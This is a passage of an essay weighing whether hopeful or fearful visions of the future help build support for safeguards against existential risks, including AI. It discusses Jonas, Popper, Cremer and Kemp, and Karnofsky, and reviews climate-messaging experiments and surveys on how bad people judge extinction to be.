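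Working backwards from a goal can also lead to stricter rules for some technologies and looser ones for others. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants outside experts to test the most powerful AI models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. For medicines, he proposes that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, and he fears that a flood of drugs discovered with AI would overwhelm it. Faster approval could also improve safety by helping to protect people against biological attacks.

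Drexler's argument supports restraint between rivals, but it depends on growth. He concludes that strategies for greatly expanding resources could ease many conflicts. However, the argument gives little reason to hurry. The rivals hold back because they expect a large and secure share, and a few years' delay would hardly matter if it made that share safer.

Promises of gain can also weaken protections. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that opportunity, not risk, was now driving many political decisions about AI. American policymakers had largely rejected even measures he considered common sense, such as export controls on chips, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year at stake. This is evidence that talk of opportunity doesn't always help safety policy. We can infer less from it about Amodei's own approach, which is to describe a good outcome that leaves everyone better off while also telling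 people about the dangers.

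## The case that hopeful visions distract or do harm

If promises of gain can weaken protections, people who want to prevent catastrophes might do better to avoid talking about wonderful futures. Some critics of hopeful visions think fear is a safer guide than hope when nobody can predict what a new technology will do. Others think visions of an ideal society lead to coercion, or turn one small group's values into everyone's goal. Critics also worry that companies and governments can use promised benefits to resist rules, and that work on visions takes time away from safeguards.

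### Doom before bliss

The philosophical argument for fear began as a reply to *The Principle of Hope*, which the German Marxist Ernst Bloch published between 1954 and 1959. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*, he saw the world as unfinished and thought people could find real possibilities in it and work to realize them. He called this "concrete utopia", as opposed to merely wishing for an ideal. Bloch accepted that hope could fail at any time, and his original title, *Dreams of a Better Life*, referred to a better life rather than the best one.

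The philosopher Hans Jonas set out to answer Ernst Bloch in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), whose German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, echoes Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (*The Principle of Hope*). Suárez Muller (2023), in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism*, finds two reasons for Jonas's hostility to utopias. Jonas thought that nobody could remake society to fit an ideal without violence, and that the dream of replacing scarcity with abundance, which he found in capitalism as much as in Marxism, was pushing humanity past the earth's physical limits. Bloch's record supports the worry about violence. He defended Stalin's show trials of 1937 and 1938, and in *The Principle of Hope* he suggested that people could temporarily sacrifice lesser ideals to the classless society, though he retreated from such views elsewhere.

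Jonas's proposal, as Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, starts from the gap between what technology can do and what people can foresee. Because the stakes are so large and our predictions so poor, Jonas wants us to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He thinks we recognise evils more surely than goods. People who have never asked what makes a life truly human find out when they imagine a technology that would take it away. He also holds as a moral axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. And since we don't naturally fear for people who will live centuries from now, he thinks we have a duty to imagine what might happen to them and let it frighten us.

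Jonas offers the axiom without proof. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand (2019) judges that Jonas never quite established the metaphysics he wanted to base it on. This may not matter much in practice, since most people already think it is wrong to gamble with everybody's life.

The rule about prophecies is harder to apply. An imagined disaster can teach people what they value even if it is very unlikely, as Jonas says, but a decision also has to depend on how likely it is. People can imagine almost any invention, including a new vaccine, causing a catastrophe, and a government that gave way to every such prophecy would approve almost nothing. Warnings are also hard to learn from afterwards. In a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas writes that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it is unjust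 to mock them when things turn out well. That is fair, but a warning that worked and a false alarm both end without disaster. Telling them apart requires checking whether anyone acted on the warning and whether the danger was real.

The rule has a further problem when doing nothing is also dangerous. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, for example, would cool the planet but might cause a different disaster. Suppose that warming has a 2% chance of destroying civilisation without the spraying and a 1% chance with it, and that the spraying adds a separate risk of 0.5%. Both choices put humanity at stake, so nobody can obey an absolute rule against doing so. The obvious course is to compare the total risks, 2% and about 1.5%, and spray. If the separate risk were 3%, it would be better not to spray. If Jonas's rule means choosing the lower total risk, it is close to Maxipok.

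Jonas still wanted action, though. He most feared a gradual catastrophe caused by rising production, consumption and population, so he considered it a gamble to carry on as usual and called for austerity instead.

Jonas's axiom is more useful when a gamble would make life better without averting any danger. Someone who maximises expected value should accept a 1% risk of extinction for anything that makes the whole future more than about 1% better. Jonas would refuse, however large the improvement, and I suspect most people would refuse many such offers too.

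Suárez Muller replies that responsibility for future generations already requires a vision of where society should go and the courage to overcome fear. Without a future worth striving for, politicians only react to events. This seems partly right. Fear of warming gives a government a reason to cut emissions, but not a way to decide whether to build nuclear power stations or ask people to travel less. To choose, the government needs some idea of how people want to live, although that idea can be much more modest than a utopia.

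Politics based on fear is also open to tyranny, because a ruler can use an emergency to justify coercion just as a revolutionary can use a utopia. Jonas himself wondered whether an ecological crisis might call for a benevolent tyranny and a "noble lie" to the public. Dinneen may be right that he meant these passages as warnings, to frighten people into changing voluntarily before someone forced them to.

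### Blueprints for society

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture in Brussels, Karl Popper argued that people with good intentions could end up using violence in pursuit of an ideal society. They start from the plausible idea that an action is rational only if it serves some end, so politicians should first decide what the ideal society would be like and then work towards it. But science can't show which ideal is right, and people who disagree may have no argument that could settle the matter. If the plan requires everyone to work towards the same ideal, its supporters have to win over their rivals or crush them. Building the ideal society also takes a long time, during which people would normally change their minds about what is ideal. They might then find that their sacrifices had taken them away from their new goal. The planners therefore have a reason to suppress criticism as well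 as rival plans.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also describes his practical objection. Anyone who changes many institutions at once can't tell which change caused which result, and a dictatorship silences the critics who could point out mistakes. Its example is the Soviet collectivisation of agriculture, which led to some ten million deaths. Popper at first classed the early Soviet experiments as "piecemeal" reform, the cautious kind he approved of. He was sympathetic to the revolution, and the worst facts were not yet widely known. If Popper could make this mistake, it must be hard to tell a dangerous blueprint from a bold reform at the time.

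Popper advised fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease by direct means and leaving happiness to private effort. He thought people agree more easily about evils because they can see them and listen to those who suffer from them. This resembles the argument that rival governments can coordinate against ruin when they can't agree on values. But nobody has experienced human extinction, so it isn't concrete in the way unemployment is. Piecemeal reformers also learn by correcting small mistakes, and nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone or makes a regime permanent. Some dangers therefore require people to look further ahead than Popper's method does.

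He did not object to large aims as such. He supported an international court and police force to prevent wars, and he feared that nuclear weapons might destroy civilisation within ten years. Most of today's hopeful visions are also not blueprints in his sense, because a scenario from a one-day workshop isn't imposed on anyone.

The danger grows when the people with the vision have power and think the goal justifies almost any sacrifice. If the ideal future would contain trillions of happy lives, any suffering on the way there looks small by comparison. Popper rejected this calculation because he held that no number of later generations could justify treating one generation's misery as a mere means to their happiness. His objection applies equally to someone who cites the same trillions of lives to justify sacrificing the present for humanity's survival.

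### Whose utopia

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that one utopia has shaped the whole study of existential risk. The "techno-utopian approach", as they call it, combines total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism, and transhumanism, which sees value in exploring forms of life beyond the human. Bostrom classifies a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress.

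Cremer and Kemp think that few people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the respondents were men. The second survey doesn't measure how many people outside the association would accept its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows this. They also admit that an unpopular view may be true. Their main concern is the power of a small field that depends heavily on very rich donors, works mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and now advises governments on risks that everyone bears.

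This problem would remain without the hopeful visions, because anyone who counts the loss of a good future as a catastrophe already has some good future in mind. Cremer and Kemp quote Bostrom's suggestion that permanently ruling out the transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Jonas feared that biotechnology would distort humanity's essence, which his axiom forbids us to risk. Two people who both prioritize preventing catastrophe could therefore vote opposite ways on genetic enhancement.

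Cremer and Kemp want scholars to study extinction and global disasters separately from the question of which futures are desirable. They also want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Separating the two areas of study works better for an asteroid than for permanent dictatorship, because people's political values affect how they judge a dictatorship. As a start, Cremer and Kemp suggest listing dystopias that most moral theories would reject.

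### Why described utopias put people off

People may dislike a description of a utopia even when they share its author's values. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports asking several hundred people to rate utopias he had collected from existing writing or written himself. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, and homogeneous because it is hard to describe many people living in very different ways. He thinks they also sound alien because they leave out many things we value about our lives but can't easily name.

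One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community where people work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. When he pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain, even though each feature sounds like an improvement. His impression worsens when he learns that members raise children communally and treat saying thank you as taboo.

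The utopia with the highest score let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. It also promised wealth, close friends and enjoyable activities, so freedom might not explain its success. But a version without the wealth and happiness still came third. This sort of future is hard to picture, though, because the details a writer adds can put readers off, and leaving them out gives readers nothing to imagine.

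Karnofsky concludes that the difficulty is with describing utopias, not with the idea of a far better world, and he tries to get around it in his follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*. He points out that a description of today's world might have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago. This is also a problem for Jonas, because if people recoil from almost anything unfamiliar, their recoil is weak evidence that a future would be bad.

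### Aiming for open conditions

Someone who accepts these criticisms can still hope for a much better future by aiming for conditions in which people choose well, rather than a finished society. MacAskill's viatopia is one such aim. Karnofsky mentions another, the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework of voluntary communities, in which anyone unhappy can leave and start a new one.

This is a good answer to Popper. People who haven't committed to a destination can change their minds about it without wasting their earlier efforts, so they have less reason to silence critics. They can also try institutions one at a time and keep the ones that work.

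An open aim is a weaker answer to Cremer and Kemp, who criticise the idea of a long reflection. They object that people can't tell whether they are safe until they know what would count as ruin, and deciding that means choosing between some values at the start. Transhumanists, for example, see a risk in slowing technology down, while other people see the risk in speeding it up. Nozick's framework has a similar difficulty. Suppose a community raises its children without telling them that they could leave. If the state steps in, it imposes a value on the community, and if it doesn't, the right to leave is worth little to those children. An open aim leaves room for far more ways of life than a blueprint does, but not for people who want one faith or one party to rule everybody. Its supporters should say so and not call it neutral.

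Visions that leave the aim open are also less inspiring, because they lack the vivid pictures of a good future that the previous section's case for hope partly relied on. Advocates could describe several very different good lives side by side, but someone would need to test whether readers find that moving or confusing.

### Who gains from promised benefits

A company can use promised benefits to resist a rule without saying anything false. Suppose that a year of safety testing would delay a product, costing the company $1 billion and its customers $0.5 billion in lost benefits. The testing would also cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3% to 1%, an expected saving of $2 billion, so society as a whole would gain $0.5 billion. But if the company is worth $20 billion, that is the most it can lose in a disaster. Its own expected saving is therefore only $0.4 billion, and the testing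 would leave it $0.6 billion worse off. The company can truthfully tell legislators that customers would have to wait, and it has no reason to mention that other people would bear most of the damage from a disaster.

Governments can have similar incentives. A minister may expect the benefits to arrive before the next election and the harm after it, or expect voters to get the benefits while foreigners suffer much of the harm.

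An interested party may still be right. New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, the American technology investor, was among the first to warn that regulating AI out of fear could do more harm than good. His investments in AI companies made him easy to dismiss, but the magazine argues that the question deserves an answer anyway. In the example, if two years of testing made nobody safer than one year would, it would delay $3 billion of benefits to save $2 billion, and the company's complaint would be justified.

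When a company complains that a rule would delay the benefits of AI, legislators can ask which benefits and for how long. A requirement to test the most powerful general-purpose AI models need not delay a specialised program that designs drugs. If the company warns about lost cures, legislators can offer to exempt medical work, and if it still opposes the rule, the cures were probably not its main concern.

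Warnings of catastrophe can serve particular interests too. An established company might support expensive safety rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over the kind of worldwide surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a defence against catastrophic technologies. Suspicion about motives is therefore a reason to examine hopeful and fearful messages alike.

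### Whether visions take attention from safeguards

Hopeful visions could also draw attention away from safeguards without anyone intending it. In an interview with Salon (2023), a founder of the Protopia Futures collective argued that utopian and dystopian visions both distract people from present oppression and from more liberating futures. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, makes the same objection to warnings about existential risk from AI, arguing that they distract the public from biased algorithms and threats to privacy.

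These charges rest on the assumption that attention to one subject comes at the expense of another. That is often true of a parliamentary committee with ten days to discuss a bill, or an agency with a fixed number of staff. It is less obviously true of the public, since someone drawn to the subject by a hopeful vision may come to care about safeguards too.

Hopeful visions could draw money away from safeguards even while spending on safeguards rises. Imagine a foundation that spends $8 million a year on safeguards and then starts a programme of hopeful visions. Two years later, it spends $9 million a year on safeguards. If similar foundations without such a programme have gone from $8 million to $11 million, the visions may have cost safeguards $2 million a year. If the others have stayed at $8 million, the visions may have brought in an extra $1 million. Even this comparison could mislead,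 because the foundation's directors might have lost interest in safeguards before the programme began.

A randomised trial would avoid that problem. Researchers could brief members of a parliament on a proposed safety law, and also tell a random half of them about the technology's benefits while giving the other half neutral material of the same length. If the members who heard about benefits asked fewer questions about enforcement and voted for weaker safeguards, that would be good evidence that attention to benefits displaces attention to risk. If they spent more time on the law and voted for safeguards at least as strong, that would show that attention to both can grow together.

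To study lobbying, researchers could identify the clauses that companies attack by citing lost benefits. If displacement occurs, legislators should drop those clauses more often than equally costly ones that nobody attacked in this way. They would also have to check that the attacked clauses weren't simply badly written.

Legislators could also tie the two concerns together, for example by releasing public money for a new technology only as its safeguards pass agreed tests. Everyone who wanted the benefits would then have a reason to get the safeguards finished, but also to ask for easier tests.

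## Experiments on hopeful and fearful messages about climate and society

Most experiments on whether hope or fear builds support for protective policies concern climate change. Like existential risks, climate change calls for expensive action now to prevent harm later, and governments can't do much about it without public support. It is also familiar enough for researchers to ask ordinary people about it, and campaigners have argued for years about the right tone. In 2019, Greta Thunberg told the World Economic Forum, "I don't want you to be hopeful. I want you to panic." *Can you picture it* (Troy et al., 2025) reports that researchers still disagree about whether constant fearful messages motivate or overwhelm people, while many members of the public want more positive ones.

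### What correlations and experiments can show

Researchers can ask people how hopeful they are and how much they do about climate change, then calculate the correlation, r, between the answers. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line, and negative if one falls as the other rises. An r of 0.18 is weak. If hope and action both follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 56% of people with above-average hope would also take above-average action, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. A correlation also can't show what causes what. Hope might lead people to act, acting might make them hopeful, or a confident personality might lead to both.

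An experiment avoids this problem by showing a message to a randomly chosen group and something neutral to everyone else. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a clear difference in their later answers must come from the message. Researchers often report the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. If support for a carbon tax averages 60 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20, a message with a d of 0.08 would raise the average to 61.6. In a tied referendum, a shift of that size could raise the yes vote from 50% to about 53% if it lasted until polling day.

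Even a good experiment tests the effect of a whole message, not of the emotion alone. A film about solar power may make viewers more hopeful, but it may also teach them that solar power is cheap, and either change could affect their views on policy.

### Hope and climate engagement

*Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined the results of 46 studies. "Hopium" is slang for hope that soothes people instead of moving them to act. Each study measured people's hope or tried to raise it, and also measured their engagement with climate change, which could mean changing habits, campaigning, seeking information or supporting climate policy. The average correlation between hope and engagement was 0.18, but it depended heavily on what people were hopeful about.

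| What people were hopeful about | Studies | r |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | 0.40 |
| A goal or solution | 13 | 0.26 |
| A climate message they had just seen | 9 | 0.25 |
| Life in general | 3 | 0.20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | 0.13 |
| Climate change being no great problem, or solving itself | 5 | −0.40 |

By the same conversion as before, about 63% of people with above-average hope about their own actions would be above average in engagement. For people who are hopeful because they think there is no problem, the figure is about 37%. A survey that asked only "are you hopeful about the future?" would mix these groups, because someone who expects technology to take care of every danger might give the same answer as someone who has just joined a campaign.

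People who already take action may find it easier to feel hopeful about it. *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective*, a 2023 review, concludes that collective action can produce constructive hope. The review also found that hope as a way of thinking is more consistently associated with engagement than hope as a feeling. Geiger and colleagues found no clear difference between the two, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.18.

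Geiger and colleagues averaged the results of 33 experimental attempts to raise hope and found an effect on engagement of d = 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.17, so the average effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The effects of individual messages varied much more, and a new message could plausibly have an effect anywhere from −0.31 to 0.48.

| Message or activity | Number tested | d | 95% confidence interval |
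|---|---|---|---|
| Long activity, such as a training course | 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.68 |
| You can make a difference (personal efficacy) | 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 |
| The issue is important | 6 | 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Society can solve the problem (societal efficacy) | 12 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Several of these combined | 8 | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| Action will keep conditions as they are | 3 | −0.19 | −0.39 to 0.01 |

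Societal-efficacy messages are closest to what people usually mean by hopeful messages. They included news of policy progress, examples of solutions such as solar panels, and pictures of climate marches. Twelve tests found almost no effect on engagement. One possible reason is that news of progress can weaken motivation if the problem looks solved or nobody seems responsible for solving it, as *AI-inferred expressed well-being and collective-action discourse in climate-change campaigns on X* (2026) notes.

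Neither of the long activities in the top row had a control group. The researchers compared the same people before and after, so some of the gain may have come from other events or from participants learning what the researchers hoped to hear. The bottom row compares a positive message with a warning about the harm that inaction would do, so the negative result could mean that warnings of loss work well, rather than that the positive message puts people off. The positive message also promised only that things would stay the same, not that the future would be much better.

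Support for policy is more relevant to the framing question than recycling or eating less meat. Across thirteen studies, hope had an average correlation with policy support of r = 0.13 (interval from just below zero to 0.26). Across eleven tests, hopeful messages had an average effect on policy support of d = 0.09 (interval from −0.02 to 0.19). Hopeful messages probably don't reduce support for climate policy on average, and they may raise it slightly. All these studies measured the support people reported in surveys, not how they voted.

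Geiger and colleagues think unpublished failures are unlikely to have distorted their results much. That conclusion is a little weak, because they searched only published work and their statistical test for missing studies came fairly close to detecting a bias (p = 0.09). The average effect is also so small (0.08) that a few missing failures could matter. *Hope in the Climate Crisis* (O'Callaghan, Bhullar and colleagues, 2025), a registered plan for a new review of hopeful climate messages, describes the effectiveness of such messages as still unclear.

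### Why more hope did not mean more action

The effects might be small only because the messages were weak. They raised hope by an average of d = 0.31. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.18 between hope and engagement gives 0.06, close to the observed effect of 0.08. If hope causes engagement, a message that raised hope three times as much should increase engagement about three times as much.

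If raising hope increases engagement, the messages that raised hope most should also have had the largest effects on engagement. They did, but the pattern depended on a single study of a training programme for environmental educators, which greatly increased both. When Geiger and colleagues left that study out, the relationship was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

Efficacy could explain this. People who come to believe that they can make a difference may both act more and feel more hopeful, without the hope causing the action. One team in the meta-analysis, led by Martijn van Zomeren, found that the correlation between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once they took efficacy into account. The evidence is far from conclusive, since the experiments also differed in their audiences, length and questions, and there were too few to separate these influences. Still,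 how hopeful an audience feels after a campaign is not a reliable measure of the campaign's success.

These studies also don't test the claim that hope keeps people working after fear has worn them out. Only three of the 24 experiments measured engagement any later than right after the message. Those three included the two long activities, which is at least consistent with the idea that hope takes time to work. *With a little help from my friends*, a follow-up to the meta-analysis, considers social support as a source of hope about taking action, because short media messages seem to produce little of it.

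### The 63-country trial

Separate experiments are hard to compare because they use different audiences and questions. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven approaches side by side on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant completed one short task, or read a passage from a literary text as a control. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about climate-friendly diets on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

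One of the tasks exposed people to "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. It raised willingness to share by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other task. It didn't reduce policy support on average, but it did among people who scored below about 65 on a 100-point scale of belief in climate change. It also reduced the number of trees people earned.

Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points out of 100, when participants wrote a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing to protect the climate. This task worked for people at nearly every level of belief, but it also reduced tree planting, which makes it harder to attribute the drop in planting to fear. The four tasks that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the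 reductions remained, and five other tasks appeared to increase planting.

The trial is better evidence about fear than about hope, because none of the eleven tasks simply described a wonderful future. The closest was a message about the effectiveness of collective action, which raised policy support among people with moderate to high belief but had little effect on sceptics. Belief also averaged 86 out of 100 and policy support 72 before any message could have much effect, which left limited room for improvement.

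In a related experiment, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict the American results. The academics predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on behaviour. This gives some reason to doubt confident claims about what motivates people, even when experts make them.

### Utopias that motivate and fantasies that relax

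Studies of utopian thinking come closer to the visions that advocates of existential hope recommend. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked people to imagine their ideal society. These people became more willing to criticise their current society and work for change than people who had thought about society as it is.

*From Feeling Good to Doing Good* (Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2019) summarises evidence that indulging in fantasies about a desired future makes people feel happy and accomplished but leaves them with little energy to bring it about. For example, people who fantasised most about losing weight or finding a job tended to put in less effort and have less success.

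Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013), in *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded*, extended this to helping others. They gave 81 students an article about people in Sierra Leone who lacked pain medication, then asked them to imagine the shortage solved. They told half to picture the best thing about this as vividly and freely as they could, and the rest to describe the situation factually. When the researchers asked for $25, 5% of the first group agreed to give, compared with 29% of the second. When they asked for $1, 75% and 55% agreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

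The groups were so small that 5% against 29% was one person against six. But a second experiment, on volunteering for the same cause, had a similar result. When the charity had made little progress and still needed a lot of help, students who had fantasised pledged an average of 0.06 hours a week, while students who had spent the time crossing out letters pledged 0.64. When the charity had made good progress, there was no difference. In a third experiment, after Hurricane Irene, people who had fantasised about the crisis being over were no less willing to spend five minutes raising money for sandbags, but they were less willing to spend an hour, which they tended to see as too much to ask.

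These results may differ from those of the utopian studies because of what people did after imagining the good future. Fernando and colleagues traced the motivating effect to "mental contrasting", in which people picture the ideal and then compare it with present society, so they see how much is missing. Students who fantasized freely could enjoy imagining the crisis solved without thinking about the obstacles.

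How much people are asked to give also matters. In 2018, Fernando and colleagues measured intentions to improve society, which take no effort to state. The fantasies did no harm when Kappes and colleagues asked for a dollar or five minutes. Protection against existential catastrophe often requires more, such as higher taxes or a delay to a profitable technology, so a campaign asking for these would have more reason to worry about idealised pictures.

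The content of the vision also matters. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues (2020) compared two ideal societies. One was an ecological city with clean energy, plenty of plants and animals, and just enough for everyone, and the other was a city of advanced technology and material abundance. The ecological city tended to increase motivation to change society among people who liked the idea, but the high-tech city didn't, even among people who liked it.

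Fernando and colleagues explain the difference by "participative efficacy", the belief that ordinary people can contribute. People tend to expect technology to advance by itself and see its development as a job for specialists, but they expect the environment to get worse unless someone acts. This is a difficulty for advocates of existential hope because many of their visions involve abundance through technology, and a reader could love such a vision but see no way to contribute to it.

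These explanations fit the results, but the studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which condition matters most.

### Imagined disasters and fear appeals

Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, tested good and bad futures in the same experiments. They asked some people to imagine a future in which humanity has dealt with climate change, and others to imagine one in which it hasn't. In the first experiment, people who imagined the good future had stronger intentions to take collective action, such as voting, protesting or signing petitions, than people who had done no imagining. The second experiment, whose predictions Daysh and colleagues had registered in advance, added a group who thought about the present state of the climate. These are its average scores, out of 7:

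| Task | Hope | Fear | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine a good future | 3.74 | 3.39 | 3.62 |
| Imagine a bad future | 2.79 | 4.40 | 3.96 |
| Think about the present | 2.85 | 4.22 | 3.93 |
| No task | 3.18 | 3.43 | 3.35 |

This time, imagining a good future had no significant overall effect on intentions. Daysh and colleagues explain that it raised hope, which went with stronger intentions, but also lowered fear, which weakened them. Across the sample, intentions correlated much more strongly with fear (r = 0.48) than with hope (r = 0.18). Thinking about the present led to intentions about as strong as imagining a disaster did, so people may not have needed to imagine a dystopia to be alarmed.

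*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 approaches on 7,624 adults in the United States. Imagining oneself in a bad future that people could still prevent increased intentions to act the most. Imagining a good future that climate action had brought about did not significantly increase intentions, whether participants imagined themselves or somebody else in it. These results don't quite prove that imagining bad futures works better, because the study compared each approach with the control group and not with the other approaches. Policy support was also not among the study's main outcomes.

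Their results also complicate the case for emphasizing efficacy. Teaching people how much various actions reduce emissions made them think those actions more effective, but didn't increase their intentions to take them. The bad-future intervention increased anger, fear, the sense of risk and intentions to act, without changing how effective people thought the actions were. The letter to a child came a close second for intentions. It increased anger as well as hope and determination, so one message can evidently raise both hope and negative emotions.

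A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. According to the main theory of fear appeals, Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, such a message works best when it also convinces people that they can do something about the threat. Otherwise, they may try to manage their fear instead, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. One experiment in Geiger and colleagues' meta-analysis fits this theory well. The most effective message combined a warning of losses with evidence that action works, even though it inspired less hope than the same evidence combined with a promise of gains.

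Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 people in Britain how strongly they felt ten emotions at that moment, whatever the cause. More fearful people supported climate policy more, people who felt more dread supported it less, and hope was unrelated to support. None of the statistical models explained how much people would do in the tree-planting task. The contrast between fear and dread is fragile because they are nearly the same emotion, and when two feelings usually occur together, a statistical model that separates them can give them opposite signs by chance. A survey also can't show that either feeling changed anyone's mind.

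Other recent trials suggest that it is hard to change emotions with a short text. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,654 people, some of whom read personalised, AI-written letters from an imagined person or child of the future. The letters made no significant difference to hope, fear, guilt or motivation. However, people who felt more relaxed about the future supported climate policy less, which recalls Oettingen's finding that pleasant fantasies reduce energy. Receiving a letter from the future also seems to have less effect than writing one, perhaps because writers have to think about their own actions.

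A little evidence comes from outside climate change. *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* (2026) reports an experiment with about 600 participants on messages about testing wastewater for COVID-19. A hopeful message made people no more hopeful than plain information did. A fear appeal raised fear, but the choice of message explained only about 4% of the variation in how afraid people felt. If a message barely changes how people feel, its failure to change their views doesn't show that the emotion is useless.

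### What carries over to rarer catastrophes

Short messages probably have weak effects on opinions about other long-term dangers too, at least where those opinions are already settled. An engineered pandemic or an AI takeover is less familiar, so the first message someone hears about it might have a larger effect, and so might the first opposing message. Researchers can't infer people's judgements about extinction and AI from their answers about climate change, so they have to study those judgements directly.

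Frightening messages may backfire with more people when the danger is unfamiliar. In the 63-country trial, they lowered policy support among people who doubted climate change, but doubters were a minority. Far more people might doubt that a laboratory could create a virus capable of killing everyone. But many people who reject climate change have heard the case for it many times, while someone who has never thought about engineered viruses may be more open to persuasion.

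Hope about one's own actions will be harder to create. Almost anyone can drive less or eat less meat, but few people can act on an asteroid or a dangerous AI system except through politics. One personal-efficacy message in the meta-analysis, saying that a government agency was likely to listen to ordinary citizens when deciding how much to do, may be a useful model. A campaign for pandemic defences could make the same point about a public consultation, as long as it was true.

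Climate campaigners can also point to progress they can check every year, such as new solar farms and falling emissions, whereas nobody can see the risk of extinction fall from 2% to 1%. A government that prevents a catastrophe leaves the world looking much as it did before, so an honest promise of success may sound like the status-quo messages that did worst in the meta-analysis.

Perhaps the most important difference is that in a climate utopia, people have solved the problem the policy addresses, so anyone who wants that future has a reason to support the policy. A vision of AI curing diseases gives no such reason to support safety tests, and might even make the tests look like an obstacle. The message would also have to explain why people are unlikely to get the cures safely without the tests, a connection that none of the climate experiments had to make.

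## How the public responds to messages about extinction and AI

Describing a good future may give people a reason to care about survival, because extinction would take that future away, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to support safety tests for AI. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether a hopeful vision makes extinction seem worse, using surveys of about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They told some participants that humanity would have a wonderful future if it survived, then asked how bad extinction would be. These surveys are the most direct evidence on the question.

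### How bad extinction seems

Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those participants then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. Anyone who picks the second difference thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as a catastrophe that kills 80%. Parfit picked it because survivors could rebuild civilisation, whereas extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to pick the first.

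Other participants, chosen at random, read one of four other versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In another, they made people sterile but killed nobody. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a note that humanity could recover unless everyone died. In the "utopia" version, humanity, if it survived, would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness, "better than today in every conceivable way". The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater.

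| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The reminder alone roughly doubled the share, probably because many people had not thought about the long term until someone mentioned it. The utopia version added about 27 more percentage points in both countries. These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order, but including them makes little difference. With them included, 19% of the British participants given the original version found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 67% of those given the utopia version.

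Schubert and colleagues conclude that the quality of the future matters to people. This is probably right, but the utopia version also said that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, while the reminder said only that it could. Some participants may have been responding to the certainty of recovery. Testing a version in which humanity was sure to recover, but to a world like today's, would separate the two explanations. Another of their surveys, of 183 Americans, gives some support to the researchers' view. On average, respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected it to be better tended to think extinction was worse (r = 0.51).

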